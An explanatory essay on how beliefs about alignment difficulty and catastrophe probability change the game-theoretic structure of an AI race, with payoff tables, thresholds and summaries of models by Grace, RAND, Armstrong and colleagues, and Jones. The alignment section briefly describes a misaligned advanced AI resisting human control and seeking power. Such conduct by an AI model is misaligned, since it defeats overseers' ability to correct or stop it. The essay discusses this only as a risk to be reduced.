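# How Beliefs About Alignment Difficulty Shape the Payoffs of an AI Race

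## What kind of game is an AI race, and where do beliefs enter?

In an AI race, companies or states each try to build very capable AI before their rivals do. Analysts usually describe it with game theory, the mathematics of choices whose results depend on what others choose. They most often use the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each side races no matter what the other does, though both would be better off if neither did. Whether that description fits depends largely on how likely the winner is to lose control of its AI. Nobody knows how likely that is, so companies and governments act on their beliefs about it.

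### Alignment, and why haste might spoil it

Alignment means making an AI system reliably pursue what its developers or users intend. Researchers who study AI races worry about systems at or beyond human ability. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) write in *Against racing to AGI* that such a system, if wrongly designed, may resist human control and seek power, because power helps with almost any goal. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) calls the result "loss of control", meaning that advanced AI operates outside human control with no clear way to regain it.

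Alignment difficulty is how much time, skill and caution it takes to make a very capable system aligned. The essay *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* gives one reason to expect it to take a lot. People can review what a weaker system did, judge whether anything went wrong, and fix it, but nobody can reliably judge a system smarter than its overseer, so the overseer has no dependable record of mistakes to learn from. Others think effort makes a large difference. Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* reports researcher Ryan Greenblatt's view that political will for international coordination, with heavy investment in safety, could bring existential risk from misalignment down to 7%.

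If safety effort affects the outcome, racing makes a bad outcome more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suppose that racing doubles the speed of development. Each generation of AI would then stay at the frontier half as long, so safety researchers would have half as long to study it, or to use it in their work, before a stronger one replaced it. Competition also draws labor away from safety and toward capabilities. And a developer under too much competitive pressure to stop gains little from a test that shows its next model is dangerous.

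Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum themselves set out a respectable case on the other side. Alignment researchers may need powerful systems to study, and AI may eventually do much of the alignment research. Slowing frontier development would then slow safety work too, and a pause would help less than it seems to. Experiments have not settled the matter. The *Singapore Consensus* describes assessing loss-of-control risk as more a matter of prediction than an empirical science, and the evidence so far concerns particular capabilities that could undermine control, rather than any system able to escape it fully. Two well-informed governments could read the same research and reach very different estimates of the risk.

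### The table and its games

The simplest model has two actors, A and B. Each chooses once, without knowing the other's choice, either to race (develop at full speed) or to hold back (pause, or go at a safer pace). Four results are possible, and game theorists have a traditional letter for what each one is worth to A:

| | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| **A holds back** | R, the reward for mutual restraint | S, the "sucker's payoff" |
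| **A races** | T, the temptation to race alone | P, the punishment of mutual racing |

If the two actors are alike, B's payoffs are the mirror image. A choice is dominant when it serves an actor better whatever the other does. An equilibrium is a set of choices from which no side gains by changing its own choice alone. It need not be a good outcome for anyone. The order in which an actor ranks the four payoffs determines the game:

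| Game | Payoffs, best to worst | What follows |
|---|---|---|
| Prisoner's dilemma | T, R, P, S | Racing is dominant, yet both sides would prefer mutual restraint |
| Assurance game, or stag hunt | R, T, P, S | Mutual restraint and mutual racing are both equilibria; both sides prefer restraint |
| Deadlock | T, P, R, S | Racing is dominant, and both sides prefer the race to mutual restraint |

In harmony, holding back is the dominant strategy, so neither side needs persuading to do it. In chicken (T, R, S, P), mutual racing is the worst outcome for both sides, so each wants to do the opposite of what the other does.

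The type of game affects what diplomacy can achieve. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side gains by cheating even if it is certain the other will comply, so an agreement needs penalties or some other change to the payoffs. In an assurance game, neither side wants to cheat on a partner who complies, and the hard part is making sure the partner does. In a deadlock, there is nothing to negotiate because neither side wants a treaty.

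The familiar argument "If we don't build it, they will, and that would be worse" compares P with S. This comparison doesn't distinguish the prisoner's dilemma, the assurance game and deadlock, because P beats S in all three. In a prisoner's dilemma, A would still race against a rival that had really stopped, but in an assurance game it would not.

### Probability inside the payoffs

Each cell of the payoff matrix for an AI race holds an expected value, because racing could end in victory or catastrophe. The expected value is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. The catastrophe probability, q, is an actor's estimate of the chance that the AI built in the race is misaligned and ruins everyone. A change in q can change the payoff in every cell that involves racing.

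In *Let's think about slowing down AI*, Katja Grace (2022), who founded the research group AI Impacts, begins with an ordinary arms race. Building weapons costs 1 unit, and a side that ends up with more weapons than its rival takes the rival's 10 units. This is a prisoner's dilemma. Grace then supposes that if anyone builds, there is some chance that everybody loses their 10 units, including those who didn't build. She works out the payoffs when that chance is 0%, 50% and 100%. The 10% row below is not from her essay but follows from the same rules.

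| Chance of ruin if anyone builds | T | R | P | S | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 9 | 0 | −1 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 10% | 7 | 0 | −2 | −10 | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 50% | −1 | 0 | −6 | −10 | Assurance game |
| 100% | −11 | 0 | −11 | −10 | Harmony |

In the 50% row, building alone brings a certain loss of 1 and an equal chance of winning or losing 10, so the expected payoff, T, is −1. Holding back when the rival also holds back is worth 0, so a player is no longer tempted to build alone.

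Now suppose A puts the probability of ruin at 10% and B puts it at 50%. They differ only in this belief, and agree about what winning, losing and ruin are worth and about who gets what in each event. A is in a prisoner's dilemma and will race against anyone, while B is in an assurance game and would gladly hold back if it could count on A to do the same.

Each side chooses according to the chance of ruin it believes in. The true chance determines what happens afterwards, but it can influence the choice only through evidence that reaches the two sides and that they accept. Suppose the true chance is 50% and both sides believe it is 10%. Both race, each expecting a payoff of −2, when the expected payoff at the true risk is −6 and mutual restraint would have given each of them 0. Two sides that overestimate the danger may instead forgo a technology that was fairly safe.

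*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025), a report from the research organization RAND, builds the same dependence into a model of two countries. Artificial general intelligence, or AGI, here means AI that can stand in for human thinking on most or all economic and military tasks. Each country either keeps to a baseline pace or accelerates by giving less priority to risk, and acceleration by either one harms both. If the expected advantage from accelerating alone exceeds that harm, the countries are in a prisoner's dilemma. If the advantage is smaller, they are in a coordination game with the same two equilibria as the assurance game above. Despite its title, the report leaves open which game the real race is. It also assumes that the two countries perceive the risks and benefits the same way, which it lists as a limitation of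 the model.

The effect of the danger also depends on which payoffs it lowers. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum start from a prisoner's dilemma in which mutual restraint is worth 3 to each side, racing alone 4, mutual racing 2 and falling behind 0. After arguing that a race is far more dangerous than its supporters admit, they cut mutual racing to 1. The game is still a prisoner's dilemma, with a worse outcome if both sides race. It changes when they also lower racing alone from 4 to 3, on the separate ground that the winner may not be able to dominate anyone. Even then, racing alone only ties with mutual restraint, so an actor loses nothing by racing if its rival holds back and still gains by racing if its rival races. They ask readers to focus on the order of the numbers rather than their size, but an exact tie gives an actor little reason for restraint. Grace's version gives a stronger reason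 because the danger also applies to an actor that races alone. Someone who thinks that a single hurried developer could lose control of its AI should lower T, the payoff for racing alone, as well as P, the payoff for mutual racing.

### Where the dispute came from

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, makes the best-known recent case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail* (2024). He argues that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, will give whoever has it a decisive military advantage. He compares this to the Gulf War, in which a technological lead of 20 to 30 years let an American-led coalition crush one of the world's largest armies in a 100-hour ground campaign. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence might be as decisive, and that a few months might be enough in a very rapid takeoff. He expects that China could catch up by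 building more power plants and computing clusters than the United States and by stealing American algorithms. He also argues that a dictatorship that developed superintelligence first could make its rule permanent.

In a companion chapter, *Superalignment*, Aschenbrenner describes controlling AI much smarter than people as an unsolved but solvable problem, and says that failure could easily be catastrophic. He proposes to manage this risk with a large lead, because a country two years ahead can spend six months of its lead on safety, while one only two months ahead has no margin and will abandon caution. He calls hopes for a safety treaty "fanciful" because governments alert enough to fear superintelligence will also see what it would mean to come second. He wants the United States to offer its rivals a deal only when an American victory is plainly coming. The United States would share the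 benefits and promise noninterference in return for safety rules and nonproliferation.

Aschenbrenner's case against a treaty contains two claims that the payoff table helps separate. The first is that a state would have an incentive to break out of an agreement even if its rival kept it, which puts T above R and makes the race a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock. The second is that each state would fear a breakout by its rival. Such fear can undermine restraint in an assurance game too. Only the incentive depends on how likely a state thinks its own rushed project is to escape control, and Aschenbrenner gives no figure for that. In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) adopt his premises of decisive military advantage and states that put survival first, but conclude that a race would raise the risks of great-power war and loss of control so much that states face a "trust dilemma",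 in which cooperation is the better strategy.

Grace had made the underlying objection in a 2023 essay for TIME, before Aschenbrenner wrote. She argued that some party can always get ahead and win an ordinary arms race, but the winner of an AI race may be the AI itself, in which case rushing can be the losing move. She compared an AI race to a crowd standing on thin ice with riches on the far shore. Everyone could get there by stepping carefully, but one person reasons that somebody else may sprint, and that he would sprint more carefully himself. Grace added that the racers' payoffs may differ from everyone else's. Whether Meta beats Microsoft matters little to most people but a great deal to some investors and researchers.

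She has also tried richer models, in which developers divide their effort between safety and capabilities. In one scenario that seems to favor racing, unaligned AGI has only a 7% chance of causing doom, and the rival puts all its effort into speed. The other developer still does best by putting all its effort into safety, even though this gives up any chance of finishing first, because half the benefit of its safety work passes to the rival who will win. Grace doubts that these models are very good, but they show that the two-by-two table omits an effect that could matter, since in the table one side's caution never makes the other side's AI safer.

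Grace (2026), in *AI as a Trojan horse race*, argues that the fact that companies and governments are racing doesn't settle whether racing benefits them. In the paper's analogy, cities may compete to drag wooden horses through their gates without knowing whether treasure or enemy soldiers are inside, and a neighbor's haste is no evidence about the contents. The prisoner's dilemma is still a common starting point. Root (2026), in *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence*, opens with a one-shot version between the United States and China, in which cooperation would yield the most growth but the dominant result is mutual sabotage.

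### A worked example

To compare these arguments on one scale, suppose that an actor puts the following values on how things turn out:

| Outcome | Value to the actor |
|---|---|
| It wins with aligned AI (W) | 10 |
| Its rival wins with aligned AI (L) | −4 |
| Catastrophe (D) | −90 |
| Nobody builds | 0 |

If one side races alone, it gets W and the other gets L, unless the AI is misaligned, in which case both get D. If both race, each has an even chance of finishing first, and misalignment again gives both D. In the simplest version, q is the same whether one side races or both do, so holding back protects a side from catastrophe only if the other side also holds back.

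These numbers are debatable. Aschenbrenner would surely put L far below −4. The 2026 essay *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma* treats a catastrophe nine times as bad as victory is good, the ratio used here, as a conservative assumption, but a reader commented that W could be as large as D or larger for someone who expects the winner to shape the whole future. The same reader noted that a leader who hopes AI will defeat aging has a personal reason to hurry. The table doesn't give a value for q, and two rivals who accept every figure in it may still disagree about q.

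## How likely must catastrophe be before holding back pays?

Once an actor has put values on the outcomes, simple algebra gives the levels of risk at which its game changes. *The AI Race is Not a Prisoner's Dilemma*, posted on the forum LessWrong in August 2026, does this algebra for a model with the same parts as the worked example. It argues that the race is a prisoner's dilemma only if the chance of losing control is low.

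### Two thresholds

Each payoff that involves racing combines the value of an aligned outcome, which has probability 1 − q, with the value of catastrophe, D, which has probability q:

| Payoff to A | If the AI is aligned | Formula | Worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| T: A races alone | A wins | (1 − q)W + qD | 10 − 100q |
| P: both race | Each side wins half the time | (1 − q)(W + L)/2 + qD | 3 − 93q |
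| S: B races alone | B wins | (1 − q)L + qD | −4 − 86q |
| R: neither races | Nobody builds | 0 | 0 |

The model assumes that the first superintelligence can defeat any later one or prevent its creation, so only the winner's alignment matters.

T exceeds P, and P exceeds S, by (1 − q)(W − L)/2. In the example, each gap is 7(1 − q), which is positive whenever q is below 1. An actor that expects its rival to race therefore does better by racing too, unless it thinks catastrophe is certain. A higher q changes the game only by lowering P, and then T, below R, which stays at zero.

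P gets there first. Let m stand for (W + L)/2, the average of winning and losing, and |D| for the size of the catastrophic loss without its minus sign. P equals zero when q = m/(m + |D|), which here is 3/93, or 3.2%. Below that level the game is a deadlock, because both sides prefer racing each other to a world where nobody builds. T equals zero at a higher level of risk:

q* = W/(W + |D|)

In the example q* is 10/100, or 10%. Between 3.2% and 10% the actors are in a prisoner's dilemma, and above 10% they are in an assurance game. One value of q from each range shows the difference:

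| q | T | R | P | S | Order | Game |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 8.00 | 0 | 1.14 | −5.72 | T, P, R, S | Deadlock |
| 5% | 5.00 | 0 | −1.65 | −8.30 | T, R, P, S | Prisoner's dilemma |
| 30% | −20.00 | 0 | −24.90 | −29.80 | R, T, P, S | Assurance game |

If the chance of catastrophe is 2%, a mutual halt would require each side to give up an expected gain of 1.14. At 5%, both sides would prefer a halt that held, but either could gain 5 by breaking it. At 30%, a side that broke the halt would lose 20.

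Deadlock appears in this example because losing is less bad than winning is good. In the essay's basic version, the two are equal in size (L = −W) because the winner uses its AI to take from the loser whatever it gains. Then m is zero, and the prisoner's dilemma begins as soon as there is any risk. Raising L extends the deadlock. It would reach 7.7% if A were fairly content to live under B's aligned AI and put L at +5. If A didn't care who won, the deadlock would reach 10%, and there would be no prisoner's dilemma at any level of risk.

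Unequal chances of winning also move the lower threshold. Suppose A would win a race 80% of the time. An aligned race is then worth 7.2 to A rather than 3, and A stays in deadlock until q reaches 7.4%. The same race is worth −1.2 to B, so B prefers a mutual halt at every level of risk. If both put q at 5%, B would welcome a treaty but A would refuse it. The upper threshold is still 10% for both.

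### Why the rival drops out of q*

The upper threshold is the point where T equals R. B holds back in both of these cells, so A chooses between building alone and not building, just as a developer with no rival would. Such a developer would get W with probability 1 − q and D with probability q if it built, and zero if it didn't. It would decline to build when q exceeded W/(W + |D|), which is the same 10%.

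So an agreement to hold back can survive without penalties only if each side thinks the technology is too dangerous to build even if the other side doesn't build it. Above that level of risk, A has no reason to build except the fear that B will. The essay compares this to the first atomic bomb. Some scientists feared that a nuclear explosion would ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone, until calculations showed that the chance was small. If the chance had been large enough, no country would have wanted to build a bomb unless it expected an enemy to build one.

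L drops out because no rival wins in either of the cells being compared. This answers part of an argument by the commentator Hunter Ash, which the essay quotes. Ash says that building AGI, unlike building nuclear weapons, is the same act as "firing" it, and that a country that holds back while its rival builds in secret has no way to retaliate. Ash concludes that restraint makes no sense unless the probability of doom is well above 50%. In the model, q* is 50% only if catastrophe is exactly as bad as victory is good, and making defeat worse doesn't change q*.

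Ash's worry matters at a different point, though, when A can't be certain what B will do. Let p be A's confidence that B will hold back. If B does, A's own restraint saves it R − T, and if B races, restraint costs A P − S. Restraint therefore pays when

p > (P − S) / [(P − S) + (R − T)]

L affects P − S, the loss from misplaced trust. The table below shows how much confidence A needs in the worked example, where it values a rival's victory at −4, and how much it would need if that value were −40.

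| q | Confidence needed if L = −4 | Confidence needed if L = −40 |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% |
| 12% | 75% | 92% |
| 20% | 36% | 67% |
| 30% | 20% | 47% |
| 50% | 8% | 24% |

If the chance of catastrophe is exactly 10%, A gains nothing by holding back even with a trustworthy partner, so even a slight doubt about B makes it race. At 12%, the two sides are formally in an assurance game, but A must still be about 75% sure that B will hold back too. Someone who thinks a rival's victory would be a disaster can accept the essay's threshold and still reasonably refuse to stop at 12%, or even 20%, without a good way to check on the other side. The essay does call verification and assurance the hard part of an agreement. Its claim that an agreement is feasible above q* covers only incentives, not politics or the relationship between the parties.

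### When holding back means going slower

All these figures assume that if both sides hold back, nobody builds. Many proposals call for less restraint than that. In the one-shot model by Abraham and colleagues at RAND, restraint means keeping to the baseline pace, and exactly one of the two countries develops AGI whatever they do.

The country that gets there first receives A and the other receives B, both positive. Two countries that move at the same pace have equal chances. If only one accelerates, the slower country still finishes first with probability x, which is less than one half. Acceleration by either country costs both of them an amount c. The expected payoffs to a country are then:

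| | Rival at baseline | Rival accelerates |
|---|---|---|
| **Baseline** | 0.5A + 0.5B | xA + (1 − x)B − c |
| **Accelerate** | (1 − x)A + xB − c | 0.5A + 0.5B − c |

If its rival stays at baseline, a country that accelerates raises its chance of finishing first from 0.5 to 1 − x, a gain worth (0.5 − x)(A − B). The game is a prisoner's dilemma when this gain exceeds c and a coordination game when it is less than c.

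With A = 100, B = 20 and x = 0.3, two baseline programs give each country 60, and a country that accelerates alone can expect 76 − c. That is a gain of 16 before subtracting c, so the game changes when c exceeds 16 and accelerating alone becomes worse than the baseline. RAND treats c as a single fixed cost that covers misuse, conflict between great powers and loss of control. If the only cost were a catastrophe that took 400 from each country, an expected cost of 16 would correspond to an added risk of 4 percentage points.

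The risk that matters here is how much racing adds compared with the alternative. Suppose someone believes that AGI carries a 30% chance of catastrophe at any speed. If the alternative is a halt, racing adds the full 30%, which is well above the threshold for an assurance game. If the alternative is slower development, the same person is in a prisoner's dilemma, because going slower would not reduce the risk. Pessimism about alignment therefore supports a slowdown only if one also believes that more time would make catastrophe less likely.

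The RAND model has no deadlock, meaning a game in which both countries prefer racing to mutual restraint. If both accelerate, each has the same even chance of winning as it would if both ran baseline programs, minus c, so mutual acceleration is always worse for both. A deadlock would require racing to provide some benefit that both countries lose by holding back, but the AI still arrives under a slowdown.

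The threshold can be lower for the same reason. In a RAND-style choice with the worked example's values, x = 0.3 and perfectly safe baseline development, mutual restraint is worth 3 because each side still has an even chance of winning. Racing alone is worth 5.8 if it too is safe. It stops being worthwhile once it adds about 2.9 percentage points of risk, compared with 10 in the version where restraint means that nobody builds. If acceleration guaranteed victory, the threshold would be 7 points. How much speed improves the odds of winning matters as much here as the danger does. As x approaches one half, racing barely improves those odds, so even a tiny added risk outweighs the benefit.

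RAND's result depends on several simplifications, which the report lists. The cost c is the same whether one country accelerates or both do, and the model leaves out any advantage the second country gains by learning from the first. The report also suggests that hurried work might cause minor accidents and a public backlash that could slow the developer down, in which case x would be higher than it looks. A separate version of the model, in which the countries choose again each round, includes the returns they earn along the way.

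In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) set the risk of catastrophe from racing at 15%, based on surveys of AI researchers, and ask how bad a catastrophe must be, rather than how likely, for states to prefer a moratorium. They score winning without a catastrophe as 1 and, in a winner-takes-all race, losing without one as 0. They call the cautious choice a pause, but in their equations a state that pauses can still finish first, and its system is then certain to be safe. Their pause is therefore closer to RAND's slowdown than to a world where nobody builds.

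At a 15% risk of catastrophe, the formula makes mutual pausing stable between two evenly matched states in a winner-takes-all race once catastrophe is about 1.6 times as bad as a safe win is good. This assumes the outcome is fairly predictable from the states' capabilities. The LessWrong formula requires a ratio of about 5.7 at the same risk. Doubling the uncertainty about what it takes to build superintelligence lowers the first ratio to about 0.8, because sprinting then has less effect on who wins. Above a ratio of roughly 8.9, a state would pause even while its rival raced. This never happens in the LessWrong or RAND models, where one side's caution doesn't reduce the danger from a rival that is already racing.

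Roussel and colleagues also find that the leader is more willing than the laggard to hold back, whereas in the LessWrong model the leader was the reluctant one. If one state has an 80% chance of winning when both move at the same pace, it will accept mutual restraint for almost any catastrophe worse than a safe loss. The laggard will accept it only if catastrophe is more than about three times as bad as winning is good. The results differ because restraint affects the lead differently in the two models. A halt takes away a victory the leader was expecting, while a careful slowdown leaves it ahead and gives the laggard the stronger reason to cut corners. A leader might therefore reject a halt but accept a slowdown, while a laggard might do the opposite.

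### Which payoffs the danger lowers

The formulas also help to explain an oddity in Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum's matrices. Danger lowers only the payoff when both sides race, and the game stops being a prisoner's dilemma only when doubts about the winner's prize lower the payoff for racing while the other side holds back.

In the LessWrong model, any danger that lowers P, the payoff from mutual racing, also lowers T, the payoff from racing alone. Raising q from zero to 5% lowers P by 4.65 and T by 5. T falls slightly more because it starts higher. Several of the dangers that Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum list would also threaten a lone racer. One is preventive war, because a state that expects its rival's AGI to bring domination has a motive to attack before the AGI is finished, whether or not it is racing itself. Another is that advances in AI could disrupt one social system after another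 until they collapse together.

They define racing as putting speed ahead of safety concerns, so a lone racer would still run much of the risk. It may be safer than a racer with a close rival, because it could more easily stop when a test went badly. If they had also lowered T to account for the danger of racing alone, their case would have depended less on doubts about the prize. They also set aside the possibility that human extinction is much worse than domination by a rival, although they note that including it would strengthen their conclusion.

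They also question whether any single advance in capability would let its owner dominate a rival that is only slightly behind. The rival might steal the leader's model, imitate it by training on its outputs, or sabotage the leader's data centers. The leader might pull far enough ahead if its AI improved itself very rapidly, but that is also when it would be most likely to lose control of the AI. These doubts lower W, the value of winning, and make losing less harmful too. Halving both values in the worked example, to 5 and −2, ends the deadlock at 1.6% and the prisoner's dilemma at 5.3%. An actor that puts q at 8% would then move from a prisoner's dilemma to an assurance game without changing its mind about alignment.

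### How bad is catastrophe compared with victory?

The upper threshold depends only on the ratio of |D| to W:

| Catastrophe is worse than victory is good by a factor of | q* |
|---|---|
| 1 | 50% |
| 3 | 25% |
| 9 | 10% |
| 19 | 5% |
| 99 | 1% |

*The AI Race is Not a Prisoner’s Dilemma* treats even a factor of 99 as plausible, since catastrophe means a permanent loss of human control and probably extinction. It notes that the AI company heads Dario Amodei and Elon Musk have each put the probability of an AI takeover at 10% or more. With a factor of 9, that probability is high enough to make the race an assurance game, though someone who puts it at exactly 10% would have no room for doubt about the rival. With a factor of 3, the same person would be well within the range of a prisoner's dilemma. Two people who agree completely about how hard alignment is can therefore still face different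 games if they use different factors.

Intuition is a poor guide to this ratio because it depends on how someone pictures victory. A person who compares it with everyday political or commercial success will put the ratio very high, while someone who thinks the winner will shape the whole future may put it at 1 or lower. Economics offers a way to estimate the ratio from how people value their own lives.

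In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023) asks what risk of extinction a society should accept in return for faster growth. The model has a single decision-maker who weighs everyone's welfare and has no rival. Without AI, consumption per person grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, consumption grows by 10% a year, but there is a one-time risk at the start that everyone dies. Jones values a year of life at six times a person's yearly consumption, about the figure for the United States, and looks for the risk at which society would be indifferent between having AI and not having it.

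That cutoff is q* in another form. Extinction deprives society of the future it would have had without AI, so |D| is the value of that future, and W is the improvement AI brings to it. Jones calculates both and so derives the ratio that the LessWrong essay has to assume.

The highest risk of catastrophe worth accepting depends heavily on how quickly extra consumption loses its value as people get richer, which economists describe with a coefficient of risk aversion. When the coefficient is close to 1, each doubling of consumption adds about as much to well-being as the last, and society should accept a risk of up to 35%. That cutoff drops to 4.9% at a coefficient of 2 and to 1.9% at 3.

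The middle case shows why the acceptable risk falls so far. In the model's units, the future without AI is worth 325, and the future with 10% growth is worth 342. Even infinite consumption would bring the total only to 350, because consumption can provide only so much well-being. A society would therefore be risking 325 to gain 17, so the loss from catastrophe would be about 19 times the gain from success. An immediate jump to infinite consumption raises the acceptable risk only from 4.9% to 7.1%.

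Longer lives have a much larger effect. Suppose that AI also halves the death rate, which doubles life expectancy from 100 to 200 years. Jones's cutoffs for 10% growth become:

| Risk aversion | Death rate unchanged | Death rate halved |
|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% |

Extra years of life don't lose their value the way extra consumption does, and Jones describes them as in the same units as the risk of extinction. A society with a risk aversion of 2 that expected only faster growth would prefer restraint once that risk reached 4.9%. If it also expected much longer lives, the threshold would be 29%. For two rivals with these same values, expecting longer lives would therefore change the race from an assurance game to a prisoner's dilemma or a deadlock at any risk between those two figures.

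Giving more weight to the distant future can make society more or less cautious. If AI brings infinite consumption but leaves the death rate unchanged, a lower discount rate cuts the acceptable risk from 7.1% to 3.1% at a risk aversion of 2, because more of the future is at stake. If AI also halves the death rate, the acceptable risk rises above 90%, because all those future people would live longer too. In a simpler case from Jones, a fixed number of people are born each year and each year of life is equally good. Doubling everyone's lifespan then doubles total welfare, so a decision-maker who adds up welfare across all generations would accept up to a 50% chance of losing everything. Readers who find that conclusion hard to believe have as much reason to doubt this way of adding up welfare as to doubt the caution of people who reject it.

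The people who decide whether to race also have their own interests. Jones notes that the rich should be less willing than the poor to gamble their lives for more consumption, because they already have plenty. By that reasoning, the head of a large AI company has little to gain from faster growth but could gain a great deal from a longer life. According to the LessWrong essay, most government officials aren't considering life extension, but company heads may be. A reader replied that officials would start to consider it at about the same time as they took extinction seriously, since both possibilities follow from believing that superintelligence is near. If that is right, persuading a government that AI could be extremely powerful might raise both its estimate of the risk and the level of risk it would accept.

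In the LessWrong model, this interest in a longer life can also lower R, the payoff from holding back. When R is not zero, the threshold becomes (W − R)/(W + |D|). If an aging leader sets R at −5 because a world without advanced AI means an ordinary death, the threshold in the worked example rises from 10% to 15%.

But that treats restraint as permanent. Jones's cutoffs also compare using AI at once with never using it, though Jones points out that it may be best to wait while safety work reduces the risk. Waiting sacrifices much less than giving up the technology. At a death rate of 1% a year, a person has roughly a 5% chance of dying during a five-year pause, before the new medicine arrives. Someone who cared only about living to see it should still support the pause if it would lower the chance of catastrophe by more than about 5 percentage points. Older people, who face a higher death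 rate, would need a larger reduction.

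## How much safety will racing developers give up for speed?

In the two-choice games, a developer either races or holds back. A developer that races must also decide how careful to be, such as whether to test a new AI system for a week or six months, or whether to give safety research a tenth of its staff or half. Most formal models of this decision assume a safety–speed tradeoff, in which precautions slow a developer down and so lower its chance of winning.

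### A race in which caution costs points

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013; journal version 2016) models this tradeoff, and several later papers extend its model. In the model, n teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, that reflects its talent, money and other resources and is equally likely to take any value from 0 to μ. Each team also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster for everyone. The losers' precautions have no effect.

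μ determines how much cutting safety helps a team. Going from complete safety to none adds 1 to a team's score. If capabilities range from 0 to 10, that rarely makes up for a lack of ability. If they range only from 0 to 0.1, a team that drops all its precautions will beat any fully careful rival.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is the level of enmity. At e = 0 a team doesn't care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success to be as bad as a disaster.

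Suppose that no team knows anyone's capability, including its own. In 2013 Armstrong and colleagues thought this was close to the real situation, because AI organizations knew what resources they had but not how hard AI would be to build. All teams then face the same decision. In equilibrium they choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n. If one team lowers its safety by a tiny amount, ε, two things change:

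- Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Winning is worth s, and losing to an equally careful rival is worth (1 − e)s. The difference is es, so the expected gain is εes/μ.
- Its AI becomes more dangerous by ε, which matters only if it wins. It already had a 1/n chance of winning, so the expected loss is ε/n.

In equilibrium the gain equals the loss, which gives

s = μ/(en)

If μ/(en) is more than 1, every team chooses complete safety.

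With two teams and μ = 1, an enmity of 1 gives a safety level of 0.5 and a 50% risk of disaster, while an enmity of 0.5 gives complete safety and no risk. With five teams, the risks are 80% and 60%, respectively. Extra rivals make each team more reckless because its corner-cutting adds danger only if it wins, and it is less likely to win against four rivals than against one. Armstrong and colleagues therefore favor merging teams, building trust between them, and steering research toward approaches in which cutting corners gains little.

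### Harder alignment and worse catastrophes

The payoffs in the worked example imply a particular level of enmity. On a scale where winning with aligned AI is worth 1 and catastrophe is worth 0, the loss from a rival's victory is

e = (W − L)/(W − D)

which is 14/100, or 0.14. Two teams with that enmity and no knowledge of capabilities would choose complete safety unless μ were below 0.28.

Alignment difficulty doesn't appear in the original model, because a team that takes every precaution is certain to succeed. Armstrong and colleagues do not consider the case where such a team can still fail, but their method extends to it easily. Suppose a team with safety level s succeeds with probability a × s, where a is lower when alignment is harder. Cutting safety by ε now brings an expected gain of εaes/μ and an expected loss of εa/n. When the two are set equal, a cancels, so teams still choose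 s = μ/(en).

Harder alignment lowers the value of winning the race and the value of each precaution in the same proportion. With two teams, μ = 1 and an enmity of 1, reducing a from 1 to 0.5 leaves safety at 0.5 and raises the risk of disaster from 50% to 75%. Bova, Müller and Harack (2021) rely on the same property in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* when they note that a factor common to the winner's and losers' payoffs doesn't affect behavior. In *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, Tan finds a related cancellation in a race to deploy first.

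A team in this extended model might wish that nobody were building AI, but unlike the two sides in the worked example, it can't choose to hold back. It can only choose how careful to be.

If harder alignment also means that precautions slow a team down more, racers who believe alignment is hard will take fewer of them. Suppose that complete safety takes k points off a team's score instead of 1. Cutting safety by ε then raises the team's chance of winning by kε/μ, and the equilibrium becomes s = μ/(ken). Doubling k halves the level of safety, unless μ/(ken) started above 1, the level of complete safety. In the worked example with two teams and μ = 1, teams choose complete safety until k reaches about 3.6. At k = 5, safety falls to 0.71 and the risk of disaster is 29%. Varying k is another extension of the original model, though Bova and colleagues interpret μ in much the same way, as the difficulty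 of building the AI compared with that of making it fully safe.

A worse catastrophe has the opposite effect. It lowers enmity because a rival's victory looks mild compared with a larger loss from D. The table sets μ at 0.1, which makes cutting corners tempting, and keeps the other values from the worked example.

| Value of catastrophe (D) | Enmity | Safety level | Risk of disaster |
|---|---|---|---|
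| −90 | 0.14 | 0.36 | 64% |
| −190 | 0.07 | 0.71 | 29% |
| −290 | 0.05 | 1 | 0% |

Developers who fear their rival will give up more safety. A developer who values a rival's victory at −40 and catastrophe at −90 has an enmity of 0.5, and in the same race would choose a safety level of only 0.1.

Bova and colleagues study how to reduce enmity directly with a "windfall clause", under which developers promise to donate part of any enormous profits. Losing is then less bad for a developer, because some of the winner's gains go to causes they both value. Suppose enmity starts at 1, the developers pledge half the prize, and each considers the donation 40% as bad as a disaster. Their formula then gives an enmity of 0.625. With two teams, μ = 1 and no knowledge of capabilities, the risk of disaster drops from 50% to 20%.

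### When carelessness is what causes the danger

The probability of disaster matters much more in a different kind of model. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) uses evolutionary game theory, in which players copy whoever is doing well instead of calculating their best choice. Developers race in pairs over a series of rounds toward a large prize. A safe developer gives up a small part of its payoff each round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe developer gives up nothing and moves at a higher speed, v, but with probability p it suffers a setback and loses everything it has earned. Some developers are always safe, some are always unsafe, and some start out safe and then do whatever the other did in the previous round.

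When the prize is close and far larger than any income along the way, two simple comparisons determine the result. Two safe developers split the prize. Two unsafe developers also split it, but they get it v times as fast and keep it with probability 1 − p. Developers as a group therefore earn more by being safe when

p > 1 − 1/v

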